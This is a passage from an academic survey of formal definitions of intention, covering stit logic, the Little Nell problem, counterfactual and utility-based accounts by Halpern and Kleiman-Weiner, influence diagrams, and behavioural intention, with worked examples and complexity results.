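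Herzig and Lorini derive persistence instead of including it in the definition. They assume that everyone notices each event, and that an agent learns only that the event happened and forgets nothing. It follows that she keeps an achievement goal until she believes she has achieved it, unless an event surprises her by occurring in none of the worlds she has chosen. Commitment thus results from how beliefs and choices change over time, whereas Cohen and Levesque made it part of what an intention is.

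The woman who wants sun has breakfast just before dawn. The sun comes up on every history through that moment, whether she eats or not. The others therefore see to it, in the Chellas sense, that it will be sunny. She believes this, so she fails the dependence clause and does not intend the sunrise. On the deliberative version, nobody sees to the sunrise because it is settled, so if she believed this, she would wrongly count as intending it.

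As in Cohen and Levesque's logic, the woman considers possible only histories on which she eats. But whether the others see to something on one of these histories depends on its neighbours in the tree, including those on which she does not eat. Her beliefs about the histories on which she acts therefore include what would happen if she did not act.

The definition also gives the right answer about Ana. The insurer acts last, but nothing the insurer and nature are doing guarantees a payout if Ana leaves the garage alone. She believes this and wants the money, so she intends the payout.

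Adding this condition does not solve the problem of Ana's smoke. There is smoke in her neighbour's washing in every world she has chosen, and she believes that nobody else will put it there. She therefore meets both conditions for intending the smoke, even if the wind later turns. The smoke depends on her just as much as the money does, so a condition about dependence applies equally to both.

### Little Nell

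The dependence clause also solves a puzzle about belief and intention that the computer scientist Drew McDermott published in 1982. Thomason (2016), in *The Little Nell Problem*, introduces it to philosophers. Someone has tied Little Nell to the railway tracks, and a train is coming. Dudley Doright hears of this in time to save her, and reasons as follows:

1. He forms the intention to rescue Nell.
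2. He is confident that he will achieve what he intends and is able to do, so he believes that Nell will be rescued.
3. There is no point in intending something that will happen anyway, so he drops the intention.

The train then kills Nell.

Each step has some support. People need to believe that their plans will succeed, because they build other plans on them. In Thomason's example, someone who intends to spend August in London can plan to see a play at the Globe and must rule out the opera in San Francisco. It is also often sensible to drop an intention because the goal is already secure. If Alex intends to buy beer for the weekend and then finds some in his refrigerator, he no longer needs to go to the shop.

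McDermott thought that Dudley needed to believe "Nell is going to be mashed unless I save her", but he did not formalise "unless". In 1985 Andrew Haas proposed that Dudley's reason is only that Nell *might* be killed, which he can still believe after he has made his plan. Thomason replies that this gives people far too many reasons. A stock might go up or down, so an investor would have a reason to buy it and a reason to sell it. Haas's proposal also leaves Alex with a reason to go shopping after a friend has promised to bring beer, since the friend might not bring it.

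Cohen and Levesque's Dudley does save Nell, because his goal is persistent. Thomason thinks their agents are too stubborn, since they cannot drop a goal merely because someone else will bring it about.

With stit logic we can separate two beliefs that Dudley runs together:

- **(BEL Dudley ◇safe)**: Nell ends up safe on every history he considers possible. Once he has formed his intention, he believes this, because he rescues her on all of them.
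- **(BEL Dudley (STIT others ◇safe))**: what the others are doing guarantees that Nell ends up safe, whatever Dudley does. He does not believe this, because what they are doing is compatible with a history on which he stays at home and the train hits her.

The rescue would be pointless only if Dudley believed that Nell would be safe whatever he did. His confidence in his plan leads him to believe instead that she will be safe because he will rescue her. That belief is compatible with the dependence clause, so he can keep both his confidence and his intention.

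Thomason's own solution is that an agent should drop an intention if she believes that the goal would come about even if she acted on no plan to achieve it. He considers and rejects two other wordings. The first is "even if she did nothing", but if Dudley didn't rescue Nell he would be cooking breakfast, not doing nothing. The second is "even if she did not act on this plan". Suppose there are two good routes to the tracks. If Dudley did not take one he would take the other, and Nell would be safe, so this condition would have him drop a good plan.

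He also argues that a computer program could apply this rule without much difficulty. Dudley need only work out what would happen to Nell if he made breakfast, washed the dishes and read a novel, as he had meant to. Or he could record the reasons for his beliefs and check whether his belief that Nell will be safe depends on a belief about what he himself will do.

### Outcomes the agent could prevent

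Thomason's rule and the dependence clause agree about Dudley but disagree about Alex. By Thomason's rule, Alex should drop his intention once he has found the beer, since he would have beer on Saturday even if he did nothing to get it. But Alex knows that the others' actions do not guarantee beer on Saturday *whatever he does*, because he could pour it down the sink. He still wants beer on Saturday, so by Herzig and Lorini's definition he intends to have it, even while he is watching television and not thinking about it.

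Lorini and Schwarzentruber's work on regret explains what has gone wrong. They analyse "group J could have prevented p" as

p ∧ ¬(STIT others p)

In words, p is true, and the choices of everyone outside J did not guarantee it. If the plant died because Max and Rosa both watered it, each could have prevented its death by doing nothing, given what the other did. On their account, an agent regrets p if she wanted p to be false and knows that she could have prevented it. The second half of their formula for prevention has the same form as the dependence clause. An agent who expects p and meets the clause therefore believes only that she could stop p from happening. This is true of almost everything that a person wants and is in a position to spoil, such as the flowering of her neighbour's roses.

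The clause also does not mention any action of Ana's. This allows her to intend a result that she gets by asking someone else to act, which avoids one of the complaints about the earlier definition. But it makes the definition unsuitable for the intention with which someone acts. Suppose a woman is campaigning to bring down her rival and pours herself a cup of coffee between writing two letters to the newspapers. On this definition, she intends his fall throughout the morning. She wrote the letters to bring about his fall and poured the coffee for some other reason, but the definition does not determine either fact.

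Herzig and Lorini's two conditions do not require a plan. Thomason holds that a desire to get into the *Guinness Book of Records*, however strong, is not an intention until it comes with a way of getting in. But a person who has set her heart on getting in and is sure that nobody will do it for her meets both conditions, even if she has no idea how to do it. Thomason acknowledges that not everyone accepts his restriction, and for intentions about the distant future it may be too strict.

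### Chance and nature

Whether nature counts as an agent matters for events that could go either way, but not for the sunrise, which is settled whoever the agents are.

Suppose Rosa wants a spinning coin to land heads but has no influence over it. If nature is an agent, then nature sees to it that the coin lands heads on some of the histories Rosa considers possible. She therefore cannot believe that no other agent sees to it, so the account correctly implies that she does not intend heads. If nature is not an agent, nobody sees to it on any history. Rosa knows this, so she meets the dependence clause, and the account wrongly implies that she intends the coin to land heads.

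A doctor might treat an infection that could clear up without treatment. If nature is an agent, the doctor thinks it possible that nature is already seeing to the patient's recovery. She then fails the dependence clause, so on this account she does not intend to cure the patient, which is absurd. If nature is not an agent, no person guarantees the recovery without her, so on this account she does intend it.

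Including nature, as Herzig and Lorini do, gives the right answer about the coin and the wrong one about the doctor, and leaving it out reverses both. It would not help to require only that the agent lack the belief that the others see to the goal. The doctor would then intend the cure, but Rosa would also intend heads, because she doesn't believe that nature is seeing to it either. The obvious difference is that the treatment makes recovery more likely, while nothing Rosa does makes heads more likely, and we need probabilities to express that. Streit adds them to a simple stit logic in *Responsibility in NonProbabilistic STIT*, but to define responsibility rather than intention.

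The doctor's difficulty can also arise with other people's actions, depending on what an agent can believe about them. Canavotto credits Jan Broersen with first adding intentions to stit logic, in 2011. *A Logic-Based Analysis of Responsibility* (2023) presents a later stit logic with both intentions and knowledge, in which agents know no more about the present moment than what they themselves are doing. If the same rule applied to belief, Dudley could not intend to rescue Nell while anyone else by the tracks was able to free her, because he could not rule out that this person was already doing so, however unlikely he thought it. The dependence clause therefore needs a notion of belief that lets people form opinions about what others are doing at the same time.

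### Does stit logic lack counterfactuals?

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner object to stit logic in general, writing that it lacks counterfactuals and will therefore have trouble with some of the standard examples about causation. They raise this objection while discussing a stit account of responsibility by Lorini and two colleagues.

The formula for "could have prevented" is a partial reply, because it describes what would have happened if one agent or group had chosen differently while everyone else's choices stayed the same. If we treat Suzy and her backup, Billy, as choosing at the same moment, Billy's choice is not to throw. With that choice held fixed, the bottle would survive if Suzy did not throw, so she could have prevented the shattering. Her throw is an actual cause under the Halpern–Pearl definition for the same reason.

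However, this model leaves out Billy's plan. The structural causal model recorded it in the equation BT = 1 − ST, but stit logic can't express such an equation at a single moment, because agents are independent. We could instead let Billy choose a moment later, after seeing what Suzy does. The tree then has a branch on which she holds back and he throws, and another on which she holds back and he changes his mind, but it doesn't show which of these *would* have happened.

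The same gap affects the dependence clause. Herzig and Lorini gloss it as the belief that other agents "won't do it", but the formula concerns only what the others' present choices guarantee. Suppose Alex has found no beer, and his friend has promised to buy some on Saturday. On Friday there is still a history on which she changes her mind, so she does not yet see to it that Alex will have beer. Alex can therefore satisfy the clause even if he is certain that she will keep her word.

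Conditional promises are harder still. Thomason imagines that Dudley has a colleague, Dick Daring, and that each has convincingly promised to rescue Nell if the other does not. If both rely on the promise and apply Thomason's rule, both stay at home and Nell dies. If each goes one step further and realises that the other will stay at home, both set out. After another step of reasoning, both stay at home again. Thomason does not count this against his rule, since common sense gives no definite answer either. The rule at least represents a reason Dudley might have for staying at home, which is that Dick would go if he didn't. In standard stit logic, Dick's promise makes no difference as long as he remains free to break it.

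The objection is therefore fair against standard stit logic, but the logic can be extended to meet it. Canavotto and Pacuit (2020), in *Merging STIT and counterfactual logic*, observe that only a few stit logics explicitly include counterfactuals, and use an idea from causal models to build one that does. Their logic marks some choices as *deviant*. A modeller could use this to record that if Suzy held back, Billy would depart from his plan by holding back too, although he is free to do so. In *Choice-Driven Counterfactuals* (2022), they compare two ways of deciding what would have happened if someone had chosen differently, one inspired by David Lewis's theory of counterfactuals and the other by well-known counterexamples to it. Streit accepts that stit logics cannot fully encode causal reasoning, as structural causal models can, but points out that they support some counterfactual reasoning.

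### Guaranteeing an outcome and contributing to it

The dependence clause does not require the agent to contribute anything, but requiring her to believe that she herself sees to it that p would be too strict. In an example of Canavotto's, Alice shoots Dan dead while Beth, a bystander, is too frightened to move. Beth could have knocked Alice's arm aside, so Alice's choice includes a history on which Dan survives. In stit logic, Alice therefore does not see to it that Dan dies, although we would ordinarily say that she killed him. If Alice knew that Beth could stop her, the stricter definition would imply that she did not intend to kill Dan.

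What we want lies somewhere between "the others are not enough" and "I am enough". In work with Alexandru Baltag and Sonja Smets, Canavotto adds two things to stit logic in order to analyse causal responsibility. Actions have types, such as shooting or standing still, and some types *oppose* others, as hitting Alice's arm opposes her shooting Dan. The new logic can express three tests for whether an action led to an outcome p:

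- **Expected result.** On every history where the agent does the action and nobody does anything that opposes it, p comes about.
- **But-for.** p comes about, and if everyone else did the same, it would not have come about under any other action open to the agent.
- **NESS** ("necessary element of a sufficient set"). The action is part of a combination of actions that people actually perform and that guarantees p, and no smaller part of the combination guarantees it.

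Alice's shot passes all three tests. Beth's standing still passes the but-for and NESS tests, because Dan dies only if Alice shoots and Beth does not intervene. But it fails the expected-result test, because in some histories Beth stands still, Alice never fires and Dan lives. Canavotto requires an agent to pass the expected-result test and at least one of the other two, and so holds Alice responsible but not Beth. If two people each fire a fatal shot, both pass the NESS test, although neither passes the but-for test. The dependence clause would imply that neither intends the death if each knows about the other.

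Replacing the dependence clause with the belief that one's action passes tests like these would not separate Dudley's rescue from Alex's beer. Alex's watching television guarantees that the beer will still be there on Saturday, assuming that nobody else can get at it, so it passes the expected-result and NESS tests. It fails the but-for test if he could have read a book instead, since the beer would still have been there. Dudley's taking the first route to the tracks also fails the but-for test, because the second route would have saved Nell too. Dudley's action passes if a modeller describes his options more broadly, as rescuing Nell or staying at home, but Alex's also passes if the modeller describes his options just as broadly, as leaving the beer alone or pouring it away.

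Karimian, Khan and Lespérance (2026), in *Causal, Strategic, and Combined Responsibility Attribution in Situation Calculus Concurrent Game Structures*, take an approach that does separate the two cases. They distinguish having been able to prevent an outcome from having actually contributed to it, and prove that the resulting notions of responsibility apply to different cases. They start from an account of causation in which an action is a direct cause of p if p was false before it and true after it, and nothing later made p false again. Earlier actions are also causes if they made a direct cause possible or gave it its effect. Because several agents can move at once, they then look for the smallest sets of moves that were enough for the effect. On this approach, Dudley's untying Nell is a cause of her being safe, while Alex's watching television has no effect on the beer.

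On their view, doing nothing is never an actual cause. That gives the right result for Alex, but a definition of intention built on it would have trouble with a different Beth, who hates Dan, sees Alice take aim and holds still so that he will die. She surely intends his death, although she does nothing to produce it. Suppose that the petrified Beth also wants Dan dead. The two Beths then have the same goal, the same options and the same beliefs about what will happen if they move, so they both satisfy the dependence clause or both fail it. They differ in why they stand still, since the hostile Beth does so in order to let Dan die and the petrified Beth is too frightened to move.

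## Defining intention by what would remove the reason to act

The hostile Beth keeps still so that Dan will die. If he were certain to die whatever she did, she would lose her reason to keep still, but the petrified Beth would be just as frightened. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use this kind of comparison to define intention. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if she would have acted differently had her action made no difference to it.

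To work out what the agent would have done instead, they assume that she maximises expected utility, with the probabilities and utilities taken from her epistemic state. Below, a *setting* is a causal model together with a context, and EU(a) is the expected utility of doing a.

### Intending an action

An agent intended an action a if she meets three conditions:

- She did a.
- She had at least one other action available.
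- No available action had a higher expected utility than a.

The definition requires that the agent could have acted differently, which excludes cases such as an epileptic's seizure. A man who hands over his wallet at gunpoint is harder to classify. He intended to hand it over if and only if the modeller counts refusing, and risking death, as something he could have done.

The expected utility requirement treats an accident as something the agent would have been better off not doing. This is often true, but a person can also stumble into her best option, and the definition then counts the stumble as intended unless the modeller decides that she had no alternative at that moment. The definition also implies that someone who deliberately takes the worse of two jobs because she miscalculated did not intend to take it.

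### Intending to affect an outcome

To determine which outcomes an agent intends, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner first ask which variables she intends to affect, such as whether a patient lives, and then which values of those variables she intends.

The definition compares an agent's action a with a *reference set* of alternatives, REF(a), which excludes a. Suppose she instead does an alternative b, but in every setting an intervention gives some outcome variables O the values they would have had if she had done a. Call the expected utility of this EU(b, O as under a). If it is at least as high as EU(a), she has no reason to prefer a to b once those values of O are guaranteed.

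The agent intends to affect O by doing a if there is a set of variables O′, containing O, that meets two conditions:

- **(a)** EU(a) ≤ EU(b, O′ as under a) for at least one b in REF(a).
- **(b)** O′ is minimal: no smaller part of it satisfies (a).

Condition (a) picks out outcomes that together account for her preferring a. Condition (b) removes any that contribute nothing. The empty set is one of the smaller parts, so (b) also requires her to prefer a to everything in the reference set when we fix nothing.

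In Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's main example, Louis plants a bomb at the table where his cousin Rufus, who stands between him and an inheritance, will have lunch with Sibella. Rufus's death is worth 100 to Louis, Sibella's is worth nothing, and going to jail is worth −200. If planting the bomb carries a 10 per cent risk of jail, it is worth 100 − 20 = 80, and the only alternative, not planting it, is worth 0.

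Now suppose each death is worth 50 and planting is still worth 80. The table gives the value of not planting when we fix one or both deaths.

| What we fix | Only Rufus's death matters (100) | Each death is worth 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Rufus's death | 100 | 50 |
| Sibella's death | 0 | 50 |
| Both deaths | 100 | 100 |

When only Rufus's death matters, fixing it raises the value of not planting above 80, so Louis intends to kill Rufus. Fixing only Sibella's death does not remove his reason to plant. Fixing both deaths does, but that set is not minimal, because fixing Rufus's death is enough by itself. Louis therefore does not intend to kill Sibella.

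When each death is worth 50, the rough version fails. If Rufus were about to die of a heart attack, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill Sibella, and if Sibella were about to die, he would still plant it to kill Rufus, so he would seem to intend neither death. The full definition avoids this because O′ can contain both deaths. Not planting the bomb becomes good enough only if both deaths would happen anyway, so Louis intends to affect both.

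The conference and full versions of the paper treat ties differently. In the conference version, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner require the alternative to become strictly better than a. Suppose Louis ran no risk of jail. Planting the bomb would be worth 100, and not planting it would also be worth 100 if Rufus's death were held fixed. By this definition, Louis would intend nothing by planting the bomb, merely because he faced no penalty. The full version avoids this by requiring only that the alternative become "at least as good" as a.

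### A welcome extra

The definition gives less obvious results when one death matters much more than the other. Suppose Rufus's death is worth 90 to Louis and Sibella's is worth 10.

- **At a 2 per cent risk of jail**, planting is worth 96. Louis would plant the bomb even if Rufus were sure to die, because killing Sibella is worth 10 and the risk costs him only 4. He intends both deaths.
- **At a 10 per cent risk**, planting is worth 80. Fixing Rufus's death makes not planting worth 90, while fixing Sibella's makes it worth only 10. He intends only Rufus's death.
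- **At a 46 per cent risk**, planting is worth 8. Fixing either death is now enough to make not planting better, so he intends both again.

Louis's intention to kill Sibella disappears and returns as the risk rises, although his attitude to her never changes. At 2 per cent he intends to kill her because he would take the risk for her death alone. At 10 per cent he does not, because her death has no bearing on his choice. At 46 per cent he does again, because Rufus's death would not be worth the risk without hers.

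*Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) quotes a different test, proposed by the legal philosopher Antony Duff, on which an agent intends the effects whose absence would, in her own eyes, make her action a failure. If Rufus died and Sibella survived, Louis would probably not think that the bombing had failed, whatever the risk had been. The answer therefore depends less on the risk, but Duff's test needs a separate account of what counts as failure.

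### The earlier cases again

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition solves the problem of Ana's smoke. It implies that she intends the payout but not the smoke, regardless of the wind. She would still need to burn the garage to get paid if the smoke were going to reach her neighbour's washing anyway, but she would leave the garage alone if she were going to get the money anyway.

The definition also explains why the woman at breakfast does not intend the sunrise. Fixing a variable that her action cannot influence makes no difference to any comparison, so no minimal set contains it. For the same reason, Rosa does not intend her coin to land heads. The doctor whose patient might recover unaided does intend the cure, because she would skip the treatment if the patient could have the same improved chances without it. Stit logic could not give the right answer about both Rosa and the doctor.

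### From variables to values

A surgeon removes part of a patient's lung because it is the only way to treat his cancer, knowing that the operation may kill him. Suppose the operation cures him with probability 0.3, a cure has a utility of 100, and operating reduces utility by 5. The expected utility of operating is then 25, and that of not operating is 0.

To apply the definition, imagine that the surgeon does not operate, but that the patient recovers in exactly those settings in which the operation would have cured him. This is worth 30, so the surgeon intends to affect whether he lives. If the patient dies, however, nobody would say that the surgeon intended his death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore add a definition for particular values. An agent intends to bring about O = o by doing a if:

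- **(a)** she intends to affect O by doing a;
- **(b)** O = o is a possible result of a, meaning that a leads to it in at least one setting with positive probability;
- **(c)** for every other possible result o* of a, the expected utility with O set to o is at least as high as with O set to o*.

The surgeon intends the cure, which is the best of the results she thinks possible. She can intend it even if the patient dies, since (b) does not require the outcome to occur.

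Condition (c) is misprinted in the full version of the paper, with o on both sides of the inequality. Every possible value satisfies the condition as printed, so the surgeon would intend the patient's death as well as the cure. The conference version correctly has o* on one side, which matches the explanation in words.

### Intending and hoping

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think this definition matches ordinary speech when the agent can be fairly sure what her action will do, but they are less satisfied with it when chance plays a large part. If someone buys a lottery ticket with a top prize of $5,000,000, and the chance of winning is worth the price to her, the definition implies that she intends to win it. They find it more natural to say that she *hopes* to win. They have the same doubt about a surgeon whose operation has only a 30 per cent chance of success.

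They add that hope may extend to any reasonably good result. The ticket buyer might be happy with any prize over $10,000, but condition (c) counts only the jackpot. Ashton (2021), in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, agrees that counting only the best result can be "quite extreme", since a lesser one may be good enough.

At least in law, a person can intend a result, rather than merely hope for it, even when it is unlikely. Ashton (2021) surveys legal definitions of intent in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* and describes an assassin who shoots from so far away that he knows he will probably miss. If he hits his target, he intended to hit it. Otherwise people could attempt long shots with impunity. Ashton concludes that the agent must be able to foresee an intended result but need not think it likely.

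One difference is that the assassin aims, while the ticket buyer can do nothing to guide the draw. Another explanation is that "She intends to win the lottery" suggests an intention for the future, on which she might foolishly build further plans. "She bought the ticket in order to win" sounds ordinary, and it describes the intention with which she bought it. The definition is about that kind of intention, so the lottery is a weaker counterexample than Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner allow.

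### Choosing the alternatives

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner compare an action with a reference set of alternatives, rather than with everything else the agent could have done. They report that Kleiman-Weiner and others used the broader comparison in related work of 2016, but they reject it because of an example. A philanthropist called Daniel values each school and each clinic at 1. He can run programme 1, which would support 5 schools and 4 clinics, run programme 2, which would support 2 schools and 5 clinics, or do nothing. Either programme costs 1 to run.

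He chooses programme 1, which is worth 5 + 4 − 1 = 8. The alternatives have these values:

| What we fix | Programme 2 | Doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 0 |
| 5 schools | 9 | 5 |
| 4 clinics | 5 | 4 |
| 5 schools and 4 clinics | 8 | 9 |

If the reference set contains both alternatives, fixing the schools is enough to remove Daniel's reason to act, because programme 2 is then worth 9. It follows that he intends to support schools but not clinics, which seems wrong for someone who cares about both equally. If the reference set contains only doing nothing, his reason disappears only when we fix both schools and clinics, so he intends to support both.

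Adding an alternative to the reference set can also create an intention. In another of their examples, a man can save Tom and Jim but ruin his new shoes, save George and keep the shoes clean, or do nothing. Each life is worth 10 to him, ruining the shoes subtracts 10.5, and the trouble of either rescue subtracts 1. Saving George is worth 9 and saving Tom and Jim is worth 8.5, so he saves George. If the reference set contains only doing nothing, he intends to save George. If it also contains saving Tom and Jim, he also intends to keep his shoes clean, because he would prefer to save Tom and Jim if that didn't ruin his shoes.

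Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say there are principled ways to pick the alternatives, in reply to the worry that a modeller could choose them to get any answer she likes. A smaller set makes the calculation easier, people often compare what they are doing with doing nothing or with what others expect of them, and a moral judgement may call for including the socially best action as well. Ashton's survey describes the device as practical and intuitive, because in most cases we only need to compare acting with not acting. Doing nothing cannot always be the comparison, though, because the hostile Beth's action *is* doing nothing and has to be compared with moving.

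Another example suggests a better defence. A man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. Another job would pay the same and please his parents. He intends both to earn the money and to impress his girlfriend when the alternative is no job, but only to impress her when the alternative is the other job. Both answers are correct, because "Why did you take that job?" can mean "rather than none" or "rather than the other one". The reference set specifies which is meant. On this reading, even the unwelcome result about Daniel correctly answers why he chose programme 1 over programme 2.

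The same reading explains the problem with Dudley's two routes to the railway tracks. His reason for taking the first route instead of staying at home is to save Nell, but his reason for taking it instead of the second route is something smaller, such as saving a minute.

We could avoid choosing a set of alternatives by comparing the action with each alternative separately and collecting all the results. That would give Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's preferred answers about Daniel and the shoes. But it would bring back the problem of Alex, who has beer in his refrigerator and is watching television. Suppose the beer is worth 5 to him and the television 2. Watching television is then better by 7 than pouring the beer down the sink, and we have to hold both the beer and his enjoyment fixed to remove that advantage. Alex would then count as watching television partly in order to have beer on Saturday.

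Someone applying the definition must therefore decide which alternatives are worth considering. This is often easy, but the choice can change which outcomes count as intended. If Ana's lawyer compares burning the garage on Friday only with burning it on Saturday, the payout no longer counts as something Ana intended, because she would have collected it either way. A court would have to reject that comparison, but the definition gives it no reason to do so.

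### How hard the test is to carry out

With n outcome variables there are 2ⁿ possible sets to consider, so the test can become slow. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner note that checking whether an agent intended an *action* takes only polynomial time, which grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. For outcomes, we must ask whether there is a set O′ such that every smaller part of it fails condition (a). Questions of the form "is there an X such that for every Y …" form the class Σ₂ᵖ, one level above NP. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner conjecture that this problem is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, meaning that it is as hard as anything in the class. Deciding whether an action is part of an actual cause is complete for the same class.

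The conjecture is correct if the agent may have any utility function that is quick to compute. Suppose the agent has one outcome variable for each variable in a logical formula. She can either act or not, and every outcome variable is 1 if she acts and 0 if she does not. Acting is worth 1. If she does not act but we fix some of the outcomes at 1, the result is worth 1 if making just those variables true satisfies the formula, and 0 otherwise. The sets of outcomes that remove her reason to act are then exactly the solutions of the formula. She intends a given outcome if the matching variable is true in some minimal solution, and deciding whether this holds is a standard complete problem for Σ₂ᵖ.

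*The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality* (2014) proves a comparable result for an earlier measure of blame, which averages an agent's responsibility over the settings she considers possible. Computing this measure for single causes is as hard as any problem that can be solved in polynomial time with one batch of queries to a Σ₂ᵖ oracle.

These results concern the worst case. As Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner observe, usually only a few outcomes affect an agent's utility. If O′ never needs more than k variables, the computation again takes polynomial time, with k as the exponent. For Louis, the only variables are two deaths and a jail sentence, so there are eight sets to consider.

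### The version with influence diagrams

Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2015), in *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making*, had already proposed a similar definition using influence diagrams. An influence diagram is a causal network with three kinds of node: states of the world, the agent's decisions, and the utilities she receives. The definition works as follows:

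1. Find the policy with the highest expected utility. Departing from a default carries a small cost, so the agent does not act for no reason.
2. Find the *best foreseen outcome* of that policy. This is the complete assignment of values to nodes for which utility multiplied by probability is highest.
3. Find a minimal set of nodes whose removal from the diagram would change the best policy. The agent intends these nodes to have the values that they have in the best foreseen outcome.

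Suppose a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and an agent can switch it to a side track where it will kill one. If each life is worth 1, throwing the switch gains her 5 and loses her 1. She would still throw the switch if the nodes for the one person were removed, but not if the nodes for the five were removed. She therefore intends to save the five but not to kill the one.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say that their definition and the earlier one agree on the standard examples for essentially the same reasons. Both definitions test whether the agent would still act, but theirs guarantees the outcome, while the earlier one removes it. In *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent*, Ashton finds it ambiguous what happens to the rest of a diagram when a node is removed. He offers a modified version that prevents each node in turn from taking its foreseen value and checks whether the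 best policy changes.

Testing nodes one at a time raises the same difficulty as the case of Louis's two victims. Ashton considers someone who bombs his own plane and has two insurance policies, either of which would make the crime worthwhile. Neither payout counts as intended, because he would still plant the bomb for the other. One remedy Ashton suggests is to consider sets of outcomes together, as Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner do.

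The formula for the best foreseen outcome also gives the wrong answer when every outcome is a loss. Suppose a driver has to swerve into a hedge, with a 90 per cent chance of a scratch (utility −10) and a 10 per cent chance of a dent (utility −20). The products of probability and utility are −9 and −2, so the formula selects the dent, which is worse and less likely. Condition (c) of the 2018 definition compares utilities without multiplying them by the probability of the result, so it selects the scratch.

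Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues combined their definition with a method for inferring an agent's utilities from her choices, and compared the results with human judgements. They asked 100 people about stories in which a man called Hank throws a switch. The stories used eleven arrangements of the tracks, with one, two or five strangers or Hank's brother on each. Participants said whether Hank threw the switch in order to kill the people on the side track, and whether he threw it in order to spare those on the main track.

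In every arrangement, participants were more likely to say that Hank acted to spare people than to kill them. They inferred an intention to kill most often when throwing the switch killed at least as many people as it saved, or when it sent the trolley towards his brother. The model produces similar results by starting with a low probability that Hank wants anyone dead and raising it when his choice would otherwise make little sense. Its predictions correlated with participants' responses at 0.97 with five adjustable parameters and 0.95 with three.

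This is good evidence that people infer intentions by assuming that others choose sensibly given what they want. It is weaker evidence for the definition itself, because a simpler rule, that people intend the foreseen results they want, would make much the same predictions in stories with a single switch and two separate tracks.

### Agents who do not maximise utility

Ashton objects that both definitions require that the agent maximise utility and that we know her utility function. Real agents have limited rationality, and their utilities are often unknown. The 2018 definition also requires utilities for combinations that may make no sense, such as an insurer paying for a plane that has not exploded. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner similarly concede that agents do not simply "have" complete probabilities and utilities, and that maximising expected utility may not be the right rule for making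 decisions.

The ticket buyer shows how much depends on the assumption. Suppose her ticket costs $2 and has a one in ten million chance of winning $5,000,000, so the chance is worth 50 cents on average. If she values only money, and every dollar equally, not buying is the better option, so by condition (b) she intends nothing. Buying becomes rational if the excitement is worth $3 to her, since buying is then worth $1.50. Not buying is worth 50 cents if we fix the prize and $3 if we fix the excitement, so only fixing the excitement removes her reason to buy. The definition therefore implies that she buys the ticket for the excitement and not to win.

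Leaving out utility does not work either. Ashton's own definition of direct intent, in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, does not require a utility function. Among other conditions, it requires that the agent either desired the result or had an alternative that she thought less likely to cause it. Ana could have left the garage alone, which would have made smoke in the washing less likely, so on a literal reading she directly intends the smoke.

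The best reply to the objection is that utility maximisation is not part of the central idea. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use it only to determine what the agent would have done if her action had made no difference to the outcome. If we can find that out another way, we can drop the assumption.

In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) give a definition of this kind, which they call *behavioural intention*. They represent an agent by the policy she would follow under each possible intervention on her environment. She intends an outcome if it belongs to a minimal set of outcomes that, if guaranteed, would change her policy. Ward and colleagues prove that this definition agrees with their utility-based one if the agent's policy is the best available under every intervention and she keeps to her original policy only when it is strictly better than the alternative.

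The behavioural test gives a sensible result for the lottery. If the organisers were going to pay the buyer whatever her ticket would have won, whether or not she bought it, she would keep her two dollars. She therefore buys the ticket for the prize, even if her arithmetic is poor.

The behavioural test can also separate the two Beths. Suppose that each has a numb foot and would like to shift it, but any movement would spoil Alice's aim. The Beths have the same utilities, so the 2018 definition treats them alike. With Dan's death fixed, shifting the foot becomes the better option for both, so the definition implies that both intend his death. (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner could reply that fear left the petrified Beth unable to move, and so with no alternative.) The behavioural test depends instead on what each would actually do if Dan were certain to die. The hostile Beth would shift her foot,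 but the petrified Beth would still not move, so she does not stand still in order to let him die.

However, the test applies to too many things. If we warm a room by other means, its thermostat switches off the heating, so by the behavioural definition the thermostat intended to warm the room. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may ascribe intentions to anything that adapts to interventions. They hold that the ascription is more appropriate the better we can model the system as a rational agent that maximises utility. The definition therefore no longer includes the assumption that Ashton questioned, but we still need that assumption to judge when to apply the definition.

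## Defining the intention to cause a particular outcome

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define an intended outcome in two steps, first defining which variables the agent intends to affect. Ward and colleagues define the intention to cause an outcome directly. Informally, an agent intends to cause an outcome if guaranteeing it under another action would make that action just as good for her. They designed the definition to apply to people and to artificial agents, including systems that learn from data.

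### Three refinements

Alice waters her plants, which makes them grow. She intends them to grow, because if they were going to grow anyway, not watering them would be just as good.

Defining intention over outcomes instead of variables removes the need for an extra condition about which value is best. Consider the surgeon with a 30 per cent chance of curing his patient. If recovery were guaranteed in the cases where the operation would have cured the patient, the surgeon would have no reason to operate, so he intends the cure. He does not intend the patient's death, because he would still have reason to operate if death were guaranteed in the cases where the operation would have failed. The patient would have died in those cases without the operation anyway.

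An agent can have several reasons for one action. Alice donates to charity because she wants to help people, look generous to her friends and reduce her tax bill. If each benefit is worth 4 to her and the donation costs 6, donating is worth 6 overall. If one benefit were guaranteed either way, keeping her money would be worth only 4, so she would still donate, and by the simple version of the definition she intends none of the benefits. If any two were guaranteed, keeping her money would be worth 8, and she would not donate. Ward and colleagues therefore let an intended outcome be part of a larger set that would change the agent's choice if guaranteed, as long as no smaller part of the set would do so. Each benefit belongs to such a pair. The charity's newsletter, which Alice also receives if she donates, does not, because guaranteeing it gives her no reason to keep her money.

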